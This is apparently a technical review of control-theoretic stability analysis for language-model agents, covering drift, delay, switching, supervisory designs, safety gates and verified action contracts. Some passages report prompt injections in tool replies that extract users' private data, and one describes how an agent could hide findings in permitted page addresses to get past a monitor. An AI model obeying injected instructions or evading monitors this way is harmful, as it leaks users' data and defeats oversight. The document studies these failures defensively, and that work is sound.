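Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a language model's gradual drift from its goal over a long task levels off instead of continuing to grow. At each turn, they gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation so far and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next tokens. Their measure D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and large if the test model assigns high probability to tokens that the reference model rates as unlikely.

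They model its change from turn to turn as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is the systematic change, η is random noise of size at most ε, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder of the goal. Suppose g pulls D towards a level D*, so that each turn leaves a fraction λ of the distance, with λ between 0 and 1. Without reminders,

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + ε/(1 − λ).

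This is the earlier bound for a loop with bounded disturbances, where the disturbance is the noise. A reminder that lowers D by δ at every turn moves the level itself down to D* − δ/(1 − λ). With D* = 6, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the new level is 5.

Dongre and colleagues' version of the bound has (ε − δ)/(1 − λ) as its last term, where δ is the average strength of the reminders. That can't be right in general, because if the reminders are stronger than the noise, the upper bound on a distance eventually becomes negative. They describe the bound as an aid to interpretation, and the corrected version still supports their qualitative point that reminders lower the level.

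In one experiment, three open models played customers in τ-bench, a set of simulated shopping and airline conversations. In some runs, the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and profile. The table gives averages over all turns.

| Model playing the customer | D without reminders | D with reminders | Judge's score without | Judge's score with |
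|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Without reminders, D stayed within a fairly narrow band, but the models performed poorly at that level, with the judge scoring them below 3 out of 5. The reminders lowered D by 6–12% and raised the judge's scores by 16–27%.

D can stay steady even when a conversation has drifted from its goal. The reference model receives the same conversation as the test model, including any earlier mistakes, so D stays low if those mistakes cause both models to drift in the same way. The judge's scores are a partial check because the judge receives the original goal.

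To test for a force that pulls D back, Dongre and colleagues used a second task. Models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. The researchers fitted a straight line to the changes in D,

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t),

and took a negative slope b as evidence of a restoring force. All their slopes are negative, but so is the slope for readings with no memory at all. Suppose D fluctuates around 15 and each turn is independent of the last. After a reading of 20, the next averages 15, a change of −5. After a reading of 12, the average change is +3. This gives a slope of exactly −1, although nothing carries over from one turn to the next for a force to correct. The fitted slopes for Llama 3.1 70B are −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them.

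Independent readings would still be evidence against accumulating drift. But eight turns give only seven changes, and the paper's rank correlations are all values that seven points can produce, so each line seems to be fitted to seven points. In series that short, even a random walk, which drifts without limit, tends to give a negative slope.

Two other details of the fits weaken the case. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope is −2.44, which makes the estimated level of 17.6 an unstable equilibrium of the fitted rule. Each turn multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44, so D would jump from one side of it to the other, further away each time.

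### Pushing a loop and waiting

A loop may stay in one place because something pulls it back, or only because nothing has disturbed it. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tried to distinguish these cases by inserting text into running loops and checking where they ended up. Most of the 37 experiments used 30-step loops with GPT-4o mini. In the main one, the model kept adding to a text, and Kaplanski clustered the recent text by its embedding.

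Because of random sampling alone, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so this rate is the baseline for measuring the effect of inserted text. When Kaplanski inserted about 40 tokens written to fit the conversation, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run they were paired with, which is only 15 percentage points above the baseline. At 400 tokens the rate was 67%, or 32 points above the baseline.

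How long the effect lasted depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out within 10 to 15 steps. After a 400-token insertion, 36% of these runs jumped to another cluster and ended outside their original one, and about 16% ended in the cluster they had jumped to. When the loop kept everything, the share of runs that jumped and ended outside their original cluster reached about 50% at 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500. Whether the same model recovers from the same inserted text can therefore depend on a setting in the surrounding software. Kaplanski points out that a loop that soon loses a harmful insertion may lose a helpful correction just as fast.

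In loops where each output replaces the previous text, between 12% and 32% of insertions moved the loop to a new cluster when Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text for one step without making it the state. Almost every insertion seemed to move the loop when the inserted text replaced the model's output, but that replacement made the inserted text itself the next state.

The clusters are a weak point because Kaplanski used k-means, an algorithm that divides any data into the requested number of groups, even if the data have no distinct groups. A boundary between two clusters therefore need not be a basin boundary, and two runs that end on different sides of it may be almost alike. The choice of endpoint also affects whether the basins appear to have an odd structure. In the loops that kept everything, the share of runs still in the cluster they had jumped to after 30 steps fell from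 51% to 32% as the insertion grew from 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. When Kaplanski extended the runs to 80 steps, the shares were 53% and 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Elsewhere the paper gives 15% for the extended runs, apparently with a different grouping of the texts.

### Agents that recover, and agents that finish anyway

Researchers can measure whether an agent with tools recovers from a fault by checking whether it still completes its task. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2024 or earlier this way in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, using about 200 tasks for each kind of fault. They cut off recorded runs partway, added a faulty tool call and let the agent continue.

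The agents usually recovered from a call to the wrong tool. GPT-4o's completion rate fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%, although Llama 3.1 8B lost 14 points. Calls to the right tool with a wrong value, such as a wrong date, did more damage to most of the open models, reducing completion by 10.6 to 23.3 points across all six, compared with 2.4 points for GPT-4o. Such a call often returns a normal-looking answer, and the agents tended to treat it as correct. Model size made little difference, since the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 lost 13.6 and 13.0 points. Removing the tools' documentation lowered completion by 2.5 to 6.3 points across the nine models.

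Xiong and colleagues also planted instructions in the tools' replies. Those designed to extract the user's private information succeeded in 78–99% of cases, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, they succeeded in 86% of cases, while task completion fell by only 2.4 points. If the researchers had measured only whether the agent returned to its task, they would have counted most of these runs as recoveries. An agent can reach its target after leaving the safe set, as did the car whose path to the lane centre went through a wall.

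### Designing a stronger experiment

To test convincingly for an attractor, researchers would start many runs from very different states and check whether they converge. For an agent that runs an online shop, the starting states could differ in stock, debts, customer complaints and the agent's notes to itself. Repeating the test with reworded prompts and each new model version would show whether the result holds beyond one particular set-up.

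Partway through, the experimenters would disturb half of the runs, for example with a false supplier message, and leave the rest alone. They should measure the state of the shop, such as its cash balance, unfilled orders and unauthorised payments, rather than how similar the agent's reports are. Because identical runs diverge anyway, they should compare the two groups as wholes, not run by run. If the loop recovers, the disturbed group's results will approach the other group's over time.

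The runs also need to continue after the agent's context first fills up. Until then, the agent can still read its original instructions and everything that has happened since, so a shorter run can't show how it behaves once the oldest text has dropped out.

Such a test requires many runs. Suppose 20% of undisturbed shops fail and the disturbance raises this to 25%. Experimenters would need about 1,100 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 runs per group, the number Kaplanski used at the highest doses, they would usually miss it.

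## Agents that adapt, switch tools and act with delay

A feedback loop can be stable under every setting of its controller and still diverge if the controller acts too late or changes its settings too often. Language-model agents are prone to both problems because they wait for tool results, switch tools and revise their own instructions as they work. Control engineers have studied these problems for decades in simpler systems, where they can calculate the effects exactly.

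### Late corrections

In the worked example, the controller reacts to the current state. An agent that has to query a tool first reacts to an older one. If its reading is d steps old, and we leave out the motor's limit, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.5x(t−d).

The latest value no longer determines the next one, so the state of the loop is now the last d + 1 values. To find out whether the loop settles, we can try a path on which each value is z times the one before. Substituting x(t) = z^t gives

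z^(d+1) = 1.2z^d − 0.5.

The loop converges from every starting point if all the roots of this equation have a magnitude below 1. Complex roots correspond to oscillations, and their magnitude is the factor by which the swings grow or shrink at each step. The table shows the roots and the path of a loop held at 1 until step 0.

| Delay d | Size of largest root | State at step 8 | State at step 25 |
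|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.54 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.06 | −1.75 | −4.88 |

One step of delay does almost no harm, but three steps make the loop diverge. With three, the state passes zero at step 3, but the controller is still reacting to the reading of 1 from step 0, so it keeps pushing down. It also pushes back up late, and each swing is larger than the last. With the motor's limit restored, the swings from this starting point stop growing at about 3.5 on either side of zero, and the loop keeps cycling around the target.

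A weaker correction can compensate for a longer delay. With a correction factor of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the loop with three steps of delay converges again, but slowly (its largest root is 0.96). The factor must still be above 0.2 to overcome the 20% growth. With a delay of five steps or more, no factor works for a controller that only multiplies its latest reading by a constant. A controller that remembers its own recent pushes can do better, because it can calculate the present state from an old reading, but any error in its model then grows over the delay.

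Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, applies the continuous-time version of this result to software agents. If an agent corrects a gap at a rate c but acts on information that is τ minutes old, the gap shrinks to zero if and only if cτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. An agent that corrects at a rate of 0.5 per minute can tolerate a delay of about three minutes, and one that corrects twice as fast can tolerate half that delay. Goujon treats the equation as an untested assumption about such agents.

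### Switching between stable modes

Suppose an agent manages two backlogs of work, x and y, and can use either of two tools. The first halves both backlogs each day, but every task waiting in y also creates a new one in x:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + y(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t).

The second tool does the same with x and y swapped. If the agent keeps using just one of the tools, both backlogs eventually vanish, although the total may rise first. For example, if x starts with no tasks and y with 10, repeated use of the first tool changes the total from 10 to 15, then to 12.5 and 8.75.

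If the agent alternates between the tools every day, starting with 10 tasks in each backlog, the total stays at 20 after the first day, then rises to 25, 30, 36 and 44 over the next four, and keeps growing by about 46% every two days. The agent always changes tools during the initial rise, before the decline that would follow. If it uses each tool for two days at a time, the backlogs still grow by 12% per four-day cycle. With three days at a time, they shrink by about 41% per six-day cycle.

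In an earlier version of *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu give an example in which an agent switches between two goals, keeping a system's state at zero and holding its output at 1. Each goal has its own controller. In the long run, one controller multiplies the state by about 0.93 per step and the other by about 0.94, so each is stable alone. Alternating at every step multiplies the state by about 1.02 every two steps, so it slowly diverges. The loop converges if the agent keeps each goal for eight steps, though two would be enough.

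The example proves that switching alone can destabilise a loop, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with well-designed controllers. The gains Eslami and Yu print don't minimise the costs they state for the two goals, and the system settles more slowly with either controller than with no control.

### Dwell time

The usual remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, which is the time that a system stays in one mode before it switches to another. To calculate it, engineers give each mode i its own Lyapunov function V_i. While mode i is active, V_i falls at a rate λ, so that after a time t at most e^(−λt) of it is left. A switch from mode i to mode j replaces V_i with V_j, whose value may be higher. Let μ be the largest possible factor:

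V_j(x) ≤ μV_i(x) for every state x and every pair of modes.

Suppose each mode has a Lyapunov function that decays exponentially at rate λ, and each switch multiplies its value by at most μ. If the system stays in each mode for longer than (ln μ)/λ, the value falls more during each stay than it rises at the next switch, so the system converges.

A strict minimum time between switches can be inconvenient, because an agent may sometimes need to make two quick changes. Hespanha and Morse proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999) that switching among stable linear systems also preserves stability if it is slow enough on average. The number of switches in any period of length T must be at most N₀ + T/τ, where N₀ allows for a few quick switches and τ is the average dwell time. Over that period, switching multiplies V by at most μ^(N₀ + T/τ), while the decay multiplies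 it by e^(−λT). If τ is above ln μ/λ, V therefore tends to zero, whatever N₀ is.

However, a system that is stable when every interval between switches lasts at least a certain time may not be stable when only the average interval does. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample.

Delay complicates switching because the controller may choose a mode that suited an earlier state. In *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, Vu and Morgansen study linear systems in which both the measurements and the switching signal arrive late. They prove that the system is stable if the delays are short enough and the average dwell time is long enough.

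A simple program can enforce a dwell time. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, place a filter between the part that proposes a controller and the system itself. After each switch, the filter ignores all proposals for τ steps. They assume that under any one controller, the size of the state after t steps is at most κρ^t times its starting size, plus a constant for disturbances. Here κ allows for an initial rise, and ρ is below 1. The state then stays bounded for every possible sequence of proposals if

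τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ).

With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.7, the dwell time must exceed 3.9 steps, so four are enough. But the guarantee is weak that close to the limit. At four steps, the proven bound on how far disturbances can push the state is 102 times the bound for a single controller. At eight steps, it is about six times.

Nakamura and colleagues' method still adapts even though it locks the controller. A learning algorithm proposes controllers, favouring those that would have had the lowest total cost so far. Compared with the best single controller in hindsight, the expected extra cost over T steps grows only with the square root of T, so the average per step tends to zero. This result requires that the algorithm is given the full cost function after each step and can calculate how past disturbances would have affected the other controllers.

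The filter also requires a known system. For linear systems with unknown dynamics, *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives a sufficient dwell time that depends on how strongly each controller stabilises the system.

### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu use this theory to describe what happens when an AI agent gains authority over its own control system. The physical system's state is no longer enough to determine what comes next, so their full state also includes the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, the active controller or tool, the workflow that connects its tools, and its current goal. For example, two heating systems in identical buildings can behave differently because one has a complaint about the cold stored in its memory.

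They divide agency into five levels, based on which of these the agent may change. A higher level means more authority, but not necessarily more skill. The heating examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the agent may change | Example in a heated building | What this adds to the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since it follows fixed rules | Turns the heating on below 19 °C | – |
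| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Learns how strongly to heat | A control law that varies over time |
| 3 | The controller, tool or goal, from a fixed list | Chooses between comfort and saving energy | Switching, and delays while it decides |
| 4 | The way its modules are connected | Adds a weather forecaster before the planner | Variables that appear and disappear |
| 5 | Goals and workflows that it creates itself, within set limits | Sets itself a goal of reducing peak demand | Control laws that change with each new goal |

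The earlier version of the paper also has simulations for levels 2 and 4. In the level 2 simulation, a controller holds a weight on a spring and lowers its own gain at a rate of γ times the square of the weight's displacement. The loop is stable with γ at 0.5 and diverges with γ at 10. Eslami and Yu attribute the divergence to the speed of adaptation, but this rule can only lower the gain. The loop loses energy until the gain is so low that the controller pushes the weight away harder than the spring pulls it back. The outcome depends on γ multiplied by the square of the starting distance, so the loop would also diverge with γ at 0.5 if the weight started about 4.5 times as far away.

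In the level 4 simulation, the agent alternated between two modes: direct control and a longer pipeline with two extra modules. The state grew much more when the agent ran each mode for eight steps than when it switched at every step, probably because the longer pipeline was unstable by itself. Requiring a minimum time between switches (a dwell time) only helps if every mode is stable.

### One margin for every change

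In the revised version, Eslami and Yu prove that adaptation, goal revision, delay, switching and reconfiguration all draw on the same decay margin. With one letter for each effect, the condition is

τ > ln μ / (λ − a − g − h),

where the denominator has to be positive and

- τ is the average time between switches, including changes of workflow;
- μ is the largest factor by which a switch can raise V;
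- λ is the rate at which V falls in the active mode without delay and with everything else held fixed;
- a, g and h are the largest rates at which adaptation, goal revision and delay can each push V back up, in proportion to V.

Suppose V falls at a rate of 1.0 per minute, and adaptation reduces this rate by 0.2, goal revision by 0.1 and delay by 0.3, leaving 0.4 per minute. If a switch can double V, the average time between switches must be more than ln 2/0.4 ≈ 1.73 minutes. Without these reductions, the minimum would be ln 2/1.0 ≈ 0.69 minutes.

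The required time between switches rises steeply as the margin shrinks. If slower tools increase the reduction due to delay from 0.3 to 0.6, the remaining margin is only 0.1, and switches must be at least 6.9 minutes apart. A further reduction of 0.1 brings the margin to zero, and the condition can't guarantee stability however far apart the switches are. Separate tests can again miss a combined failure. If adaptation, goal revision and delay each used 0.4 of the available 1.0, the agent would pass a separate test for each with 0.6 to spare, but their total of 1.2 would exceed the limit.

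The effect of delay is not necessarily proportional to its length. In the delay example, one step of delay reduces the loop's decay rate by about 3%, and two steps reduce it by about 90%. A team that doubled the measured effect of one step would badly underestimate the effect of two.

Eslami and Yu tested the switching limit in simulation on a second-order linear system. The formula predicted that switches had to be at least 1.30 seconds apart, and the loop became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. These figures are consistent with the theorem, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the true limit should be at or below the predicted one. However, a caption in the paper gives the observed limit as about 1.35 seconds, which would mean that the loop became unstable even when the theorem's condition was met. The prediction also uses a decay rate of 0.609 taken from one mode's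 matrix alone, without the matrix for the delayed feedback. The close match is therefore weak support for the full theorem, and engineers could calculate the limit for this system directly.

### Hysteresis

An agent can avoid rapid switching without a timer by using *hysteresis*, which means that the threshold for switching one way differs from the threshold for switching back. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. With a single threshold at 20 °C, it could turn the heating on and off many times a minute.

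Eslami and Yu use hysteresis to enforce the dwell time. Suppose an agent scores each of its tools from 0 to 100 and switches only when another tool leads the current one by 10 points. Each score can change by at most 2 points per minute, so the gap between two scores can change by at most 4. Just after a switch, the new tool has the highest score, so another tool must gain at least 10 points on it before the agent can switch again. Switches are therefore at least 2.5 minutes apart, which is longer than the required 1.73 minutes. A 5-point lead would guarantee only 1.25 minutes.

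Goujon quotes a formula that Hespanha and Morse derived for a kind of supervisor that compares modes by their recent performance. The average dwell time is ln(1 + p)/(2fm), where p is the relative improvement required for a switch, f is the rate at which old performance fades from the scores, and m is the number of modes. With p at 10%, f at 0.0005 per second and eight modes, this gives about 12 seconds. Raising p to 21% doubles it to about 24 seconds. Goujon notes that the formula assumes a linear process with bounded noise, which has not been established for AI agents, so for them it gives an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a proof.

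Both calculations require scores that change gradually. A language model's assessment of a tool can drop from 90 to 10 after one error message, and then a required lead of 10 points guarantees no dwell time. Averaging the scores over several minutes would make them change more slowly, but the agent would then act on older information, and this delay reduces the same margin. A timer such as Nakamura and colleagues' filter works even if the scores jump.

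However, a timer can be dangerous in other ways. If the active tool starts deleting the wrong files, the agent should be able to stop immediately. Waiting is safe in Nakamura and colleagues' setting because every controller on the list is stable. An agent whose tools lack that property would need an emergency stop that bypasses the timer, and a proof would have to cover what happens after the stop.

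### From linear systems to language models

Nobody has measured the constants in Eslami and Yu's inequality for any language model. Averaging results from test runs would not give these constants, because they are worst-case values, like the gains in the small-gain theorem.

Measuring these constants requires a Lyapunov function for each mode. Engineers can find one for a heating controller, but for an agent that searches the web in one mode and edits code in another, they would first have to define a quantity that falls in both modes. The number of failing tests might fall while the agent edits code, but it doesn't change while the agent searches, so the decay rate in that mode is zero.

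The condition on μ also requires all the modes to share one target. V_i is zero at mode i's target, so V_j ≤ μV_i forces V_j to be zero there too. A building controller that changes how quickly it reaches 20 °C can meet this condition, but one that changes its target to 18 °C can't. If the goal keeps moving, one can at best prove that the state stays within some distance of it, as with a disturbance that never stops.

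The theory also does not cover misunderstandings. Eslami and Yu represent the message an agent receives as the intended message plus an interpretation error, but they treat this error only conceptually and leave its analysis to future work. Bounding the error would be hard because missing a single "not" can reverse an instruction.

Nakamura and colleagues' bound on the state carries over best because it requires no assumptions about how the agent makes its choices. It holds for every sequence of proposals, so a language model could make them, even if it misreads its instructions or changes its proposal at every step. The bound's assumptions are about the physical system, the disturbances and the list of controllers, which engineers can analyse without knowing anything about the language model. But the cost guarantee depends on Nakamura and colleagues' own learning algorithm. With a language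 model in its place, the state would still stay within the bound, but the model could pick the highest-cost controller every time.

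## Placing a language model above a certified inner loop

Many engineers now keep the language model out of the part of the system that needs a stability proof. They run the machine with a fast controller that they can analyse, and let a slow language model change only that controller's targets, limits or mode. The machine and the fast controller form the *inner loop*, and the language model is the *supervisor*.

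*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this design in communication networks, vehicles, robots and power systems, and finds that guarantees weaken as the language model controls the motors and valves more directly. If a model writes a controller's code in advance, engineers can verify the code before they use it. If the model supervises an inner loop, that loop can keep its stability proof. A model that outputs movements directly, as the robot model RT-2 does, has essentially no formal guarantee. Supervision also suits language models because they take seconds or minutes to respond, while many inner loops run in milliseconds.

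### From the prompt to the valve

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, placed a language model above the controller of a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates two liquids by boiling. The top product should contain 99% of the lighter liquid and the bottom product 1%. Every five minutes, the system makes one decision:

1. A program writes the current purities, flows, accumulated error and feed conditions into a prompt.
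2. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, returns a target purity for each product and a reason.
3. A rule-based program checks that the targets are physically possible and in the right order. If they fail, the model can revise them twice. After that, the system reuses the last accepted targets, or stops the run if there are none.
4. A gate copies the column's current state and simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets. If the simulation breaks any of nine limits on purities, liquid levels and flows, the gate substitutes the last targets it accepted.
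5. A rate limiter makes the targets change gradually.
6. The inner controller adjusts how much liquid returns to the top of the column and how much vapour rises from the bottom.

The language model therefore never sets a flow itself. Rosenthal bases the safety argument on the gate, which forecasts only 30 minutes ahead, whereas a certificate for the inner loop would cover all later times. The gate's forecasts were unusually accurate in these tests because the "real" column was the same simulation the gate used to make them. On a physical column, the forecasts would contain model errors.

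### Language-model faults as network faults

Engineers have long studied controllers that receive their data over unreliable networks. Du and Chan point out that a language-model supervisor causes similar problems, so some of the same mathematics may apply. The table illustrates their comparison with an invented example in which a language model sets a building's target temperature.

| Language-model fault | Counterpart in networked control | In the building |
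|---|---|---|
| Slow response | Delay | The new target suits the temperature of a minute ago |
| Failed call | Lost packet | The heating keeps the last target |
| Output made of tokens | Quantisation (rounding to a fixed set of values) | Whole-degree targets are up to 0.5 °C off |
| Plausible but false output | Bounded disturbance | The model sends 24 °C when 20 °C is right |
| Calls at irregular times | Event-triggered sampling | The model runs only when the room drifts by a degree |

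Slow or failed calls to the language model do limited harm because the inner loop keeps working towards its last target, although that target may no longer suit the conditions. If the supervisor reacts to the machine's state, it and the machine form a second feedback loop, and the earlier results on delay apply to that loop.

Quantisation is a less convincing comparison because a rounded number stays close to the original, while one extra token can turn a target of 20 into 200. Du and Chan treat false output as a disturbance rather than a lost packet because the inner loop receives and acts on it. The hardest question about the design is whether that disturbance is bounded.

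### From a wrong target to a wrong input

Du and Chan write the supervisor's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. If the inner controller's action changes by at most L per unit of change in θ, then

size of the input error ≤ L · size of δ.

Suppose the language model chooses a target r for the loop in the worked example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). The inner controller applies u = −0.5x + 0.3r, clipped to between −1 and 1 as before. While the motor stays within its limits, x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.3r, which converges to r. If r is off by δ, the input is off by 0.3δ, so L is 0.3. The earlier disturbance bound then limits the shift in the state to at most 0.3δ/0.3 = δ. If the target is wrong by 0.5, the state settles 0.5 from where it should be.

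Du and Chan generalise this step. If the inner loop with ideal settings is input-to-state stable and the language model's error is bounded in probability, the whole system should stay near its goal. How near depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls to the model. They call this a design template, not a theorem, because each application needs its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing.

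Those assumptions are easier to meet for targets than for other settings. If the language model chooses the gain k in u = −kx, an error δ in k changes the input by δx, which grows with the state. The bad copy from the first section had this kind of error (k was 0.1 instead of 0.5), and its loop diverged. If the model chooses between modes, there may be no meaningful distance between the right mode and the wrong one, and the engineer needs the theory of switching and dwell time instead.

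A bound in probability also allows occasional large errors, which become more likely over repeated calls. Du and Chan assume that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most some β(ε). If that chance is 0.1% per call and the errors are independent, a supervisor that runs every five minutes has a 25% chance of making at least one such error in a day. In the example, one bad target can be enough to lose control of the system. If the state is at 4 and the model sets a target of 6, the state moves to 4.60 and then to 5.02, where the motor can no longer bring it back.

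### Does a wrong goal have a size?

Du and Chan acknowledge that nobody can yet bound δ in general. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities don't measure its true error rate. Some planners use *conformal prediction*, a statistical calibration method, to defer to a person when uncertain, but this doesn't give the uniform bound that the template needs. Du and Chan report that there are almost no Lyapunov proofs for systems with a language model in the loop, and they consider this the field's central open problem.

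A more basic objection, which better statistics would not remove, is that the formula θ = θ* + δ assumes that an ideal setting exists and that distance from it measures how bad an error is. That is reasonable for a room temperature. But if a supervisor tries to reduce the number of recorded alarms when people wanted fewer faults, the difference between the two goals can't be measured in degrees. Treating that difference as a bounded disturbance may then assume what a safety proof should establish.

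Even when every danger is measured, combining the measures into a single score can hide a problem, because an improvement in one measure can offset a dangerous change in another. *SiLR* (2026) compares gates that admit or block an agent's actions in two simulated energy systems. The test set contained 558 unsafe single steps in one system and 11,311 in the other. Only the gate that compared all the safety measures separately admitted none of these steps in either system.

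The best reply to the objection is that a goal can affect the machine only through the settings that the interface accepts. Suppose a program clips every target in the worked example to the range from −4 to 4. A state in that range then stays there, whatever the model's goal. Within the motor's limits, the next state is 0.7x + 0.3r, a weighted average of two numbers in the range. When the motor is at its limit, the next state is also in the range. For example, a state of 4 moves to 1.2 × 4 − 1 = 3.8. This proof covers every sequence of targets and needs no estimate of the model's error.

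Clipping the targets is not always enough. The overcorrecting car from the first section, with a target r, follows

x(t+1) = r − 0.9(x(t) − r).

The car converges to any fixed target. But if the supervisor alternates the target between 1 metre left and 1 metre right of the lane centre, each change adds to the last overshoot. After ten steps, a car that started in the centre is more than 12 metres away, and the swings approach 19 metres. Engineers therefore have to prove that the inner loop stays safe for every allowed sequence of targets, or limit how fast the targets can change.

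The guarantee in the reply is also weaker than the one in the original template. With targets between −4 and 4, the error can be as large as 8, so the model can hold the state at −4 when people want it at 4. The limits keep the state inside the safe set, but reaching the right target still depends on the model.

### Finite lists and checked boundaries

Some recent papers build such limits into a system's interface and prove theorems about the result. *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) applies this to cyber defence. Its agent sets the policies of software that detects and blocks attacks on a company's computers. The agent uses deterministic tools to calculate best responses in a game between attacker and defender, update estimates from sensor data and analyse attack graphs, which map an intruder's possible routes through a network. The tools' output interface restricts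 the agent to a finite list of actions.

Prinos and colleagues give a Lyapunov function for the loop and check the proof in Lean. The proof establishes input-to-state stability, with the attacker as the disturbance. Two corollaries extend the result to any controller and any attacker that choose from the given lists, so the theorem doesn't require a capable language model. The guarantee applies to the real contest only if the lists and the equations describe it correctly. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who uses a technique missing from the list, and Lean can't detect the omission.

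Prinos and colleagues report that their claims held with a margin on 282 attack graphs from real companies. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a simple greedy program, and that payoff was identical in all 40 runs at four temperature settings. In another 40 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on worse defences but never left the list. The interface enforces the list, so those runs mainly test the software. Haiku's poorer results show that a valid certificate doesn't make the controller choose well. In *Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production*, the security company Horizon3.ai presents this approach as safe to deploy. The theorem doesn't support a claim that strong, because real attackers can invent new techniques.

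Fixed selection rules, an older technique from process control, can play a similar role. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, give each feedback loop its own language-model operator and use fixed rules to settle any conflict between operators. A *MAX selector*, for instance, passes on the highest value it receives. If one operator in a barn outputs a fan speed of 20% to save heat and another outputs 50% to remove moisture, the fan runs at 50%.

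These rules are guaranteed to resolve every conflict between constraints in the same way, whatever the models output. The guarantee comes from how the components are connected and doesn't prove that the barn's temperature or humidity converges. The rules also can't correct a bad request. If the moisture operator mistakenly requests 10%, the selector chooses 20% and the barn stays damp. Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design in a simulated four-day dairy barn scenario, with a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, making a decision every five minutes on a consumer graphics card. They also tried replacing the fixed rules with a Claude model, but the guarantee doesn't apply to that version because it depends on the rules being deterministic.

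*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a theorem about an agent's effects on other computers rather than on a physical plant. Its *contract* lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of action, the budgets, and where the agent may send each kind of information. A monitor checks every attempted effect against the contract and the record of earlier effects, and blocks any that would break the contract.

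Every record of completed effects provably satisfies the contract, because an empty record satisfies it and the monitor never adds an effect that would break it. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so it holds even if an attacker has taken over the agent. David and colleagues checked the core of the theory in Lean.

One example is an agent that tests a client's website for weaknesses. It may send up to 10,000 requests, only to the client's domain and only of two types that normally just read pages. In a sample of six requests, the monitor allows three. It blocks one that follows a redirect to another domain, one that would submit an attack through a login form, and one, prompted by hidden instructions on a web page, that would send the findings to an attacker.

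The theorem depends on *complete mediation*: every effect must reach the monitor, correctly described, before it happens. A monitor in the operating system can detect which computer the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a form. Designers can also be wrong about which channels exist, as OpenAI was in its July 2026 evaluation. Lean checks the theorem but not whether a real monitor covers every channel.

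The contract also doesn't control the content of permitted requests. An agent could hide its findings in the address of a page on the client's own site, and an attacker who controls that site could read them. David and colleagues therefore offer only a limited guarantee against disclosure when the attacker sees all of the agent's traffic. The theorem covers only what the agent must not do, so an agent that sends no requests satisfies it.

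### What limits cost and what they still allow

Limits can rule out useful settings along with dangerous ones. In the worked example without disturbances, the inner loop can hold any target strictly between −5 and 5. If disturbances of up to 0.3 are possible, the state can settle as much as 1 away from its target, and the motor can't reliably bring it back from beyond 3.5 in either direction. To guarantee recovery, a program must therefore restrict targets to between −2.5 and 2.5, half the original range.

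Rosenthal measured a similar drawback in 200 runs with the gate on the distillation column. The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the specified top purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit, so even a slight overshoot by the inner controller broke the limit. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the specified target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first decision because the correct target failed the check by 0.05 percentage points and there was no earlier target to fall back on. A small gap between the specification and the limit would avoid these blocks, but it would require a looser limit or a lower target purity.

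Blocking the supervisor's proposals does not always increase error. Under normal operating conditions, in three of the five test scenarios, the gate rejected 11 of the 12 proposals in every run and held the targets at the specification. The language model had no influence after the first decision, yet the accumulated error was no higher than without the gate, and it was lower in two of these scenarios.

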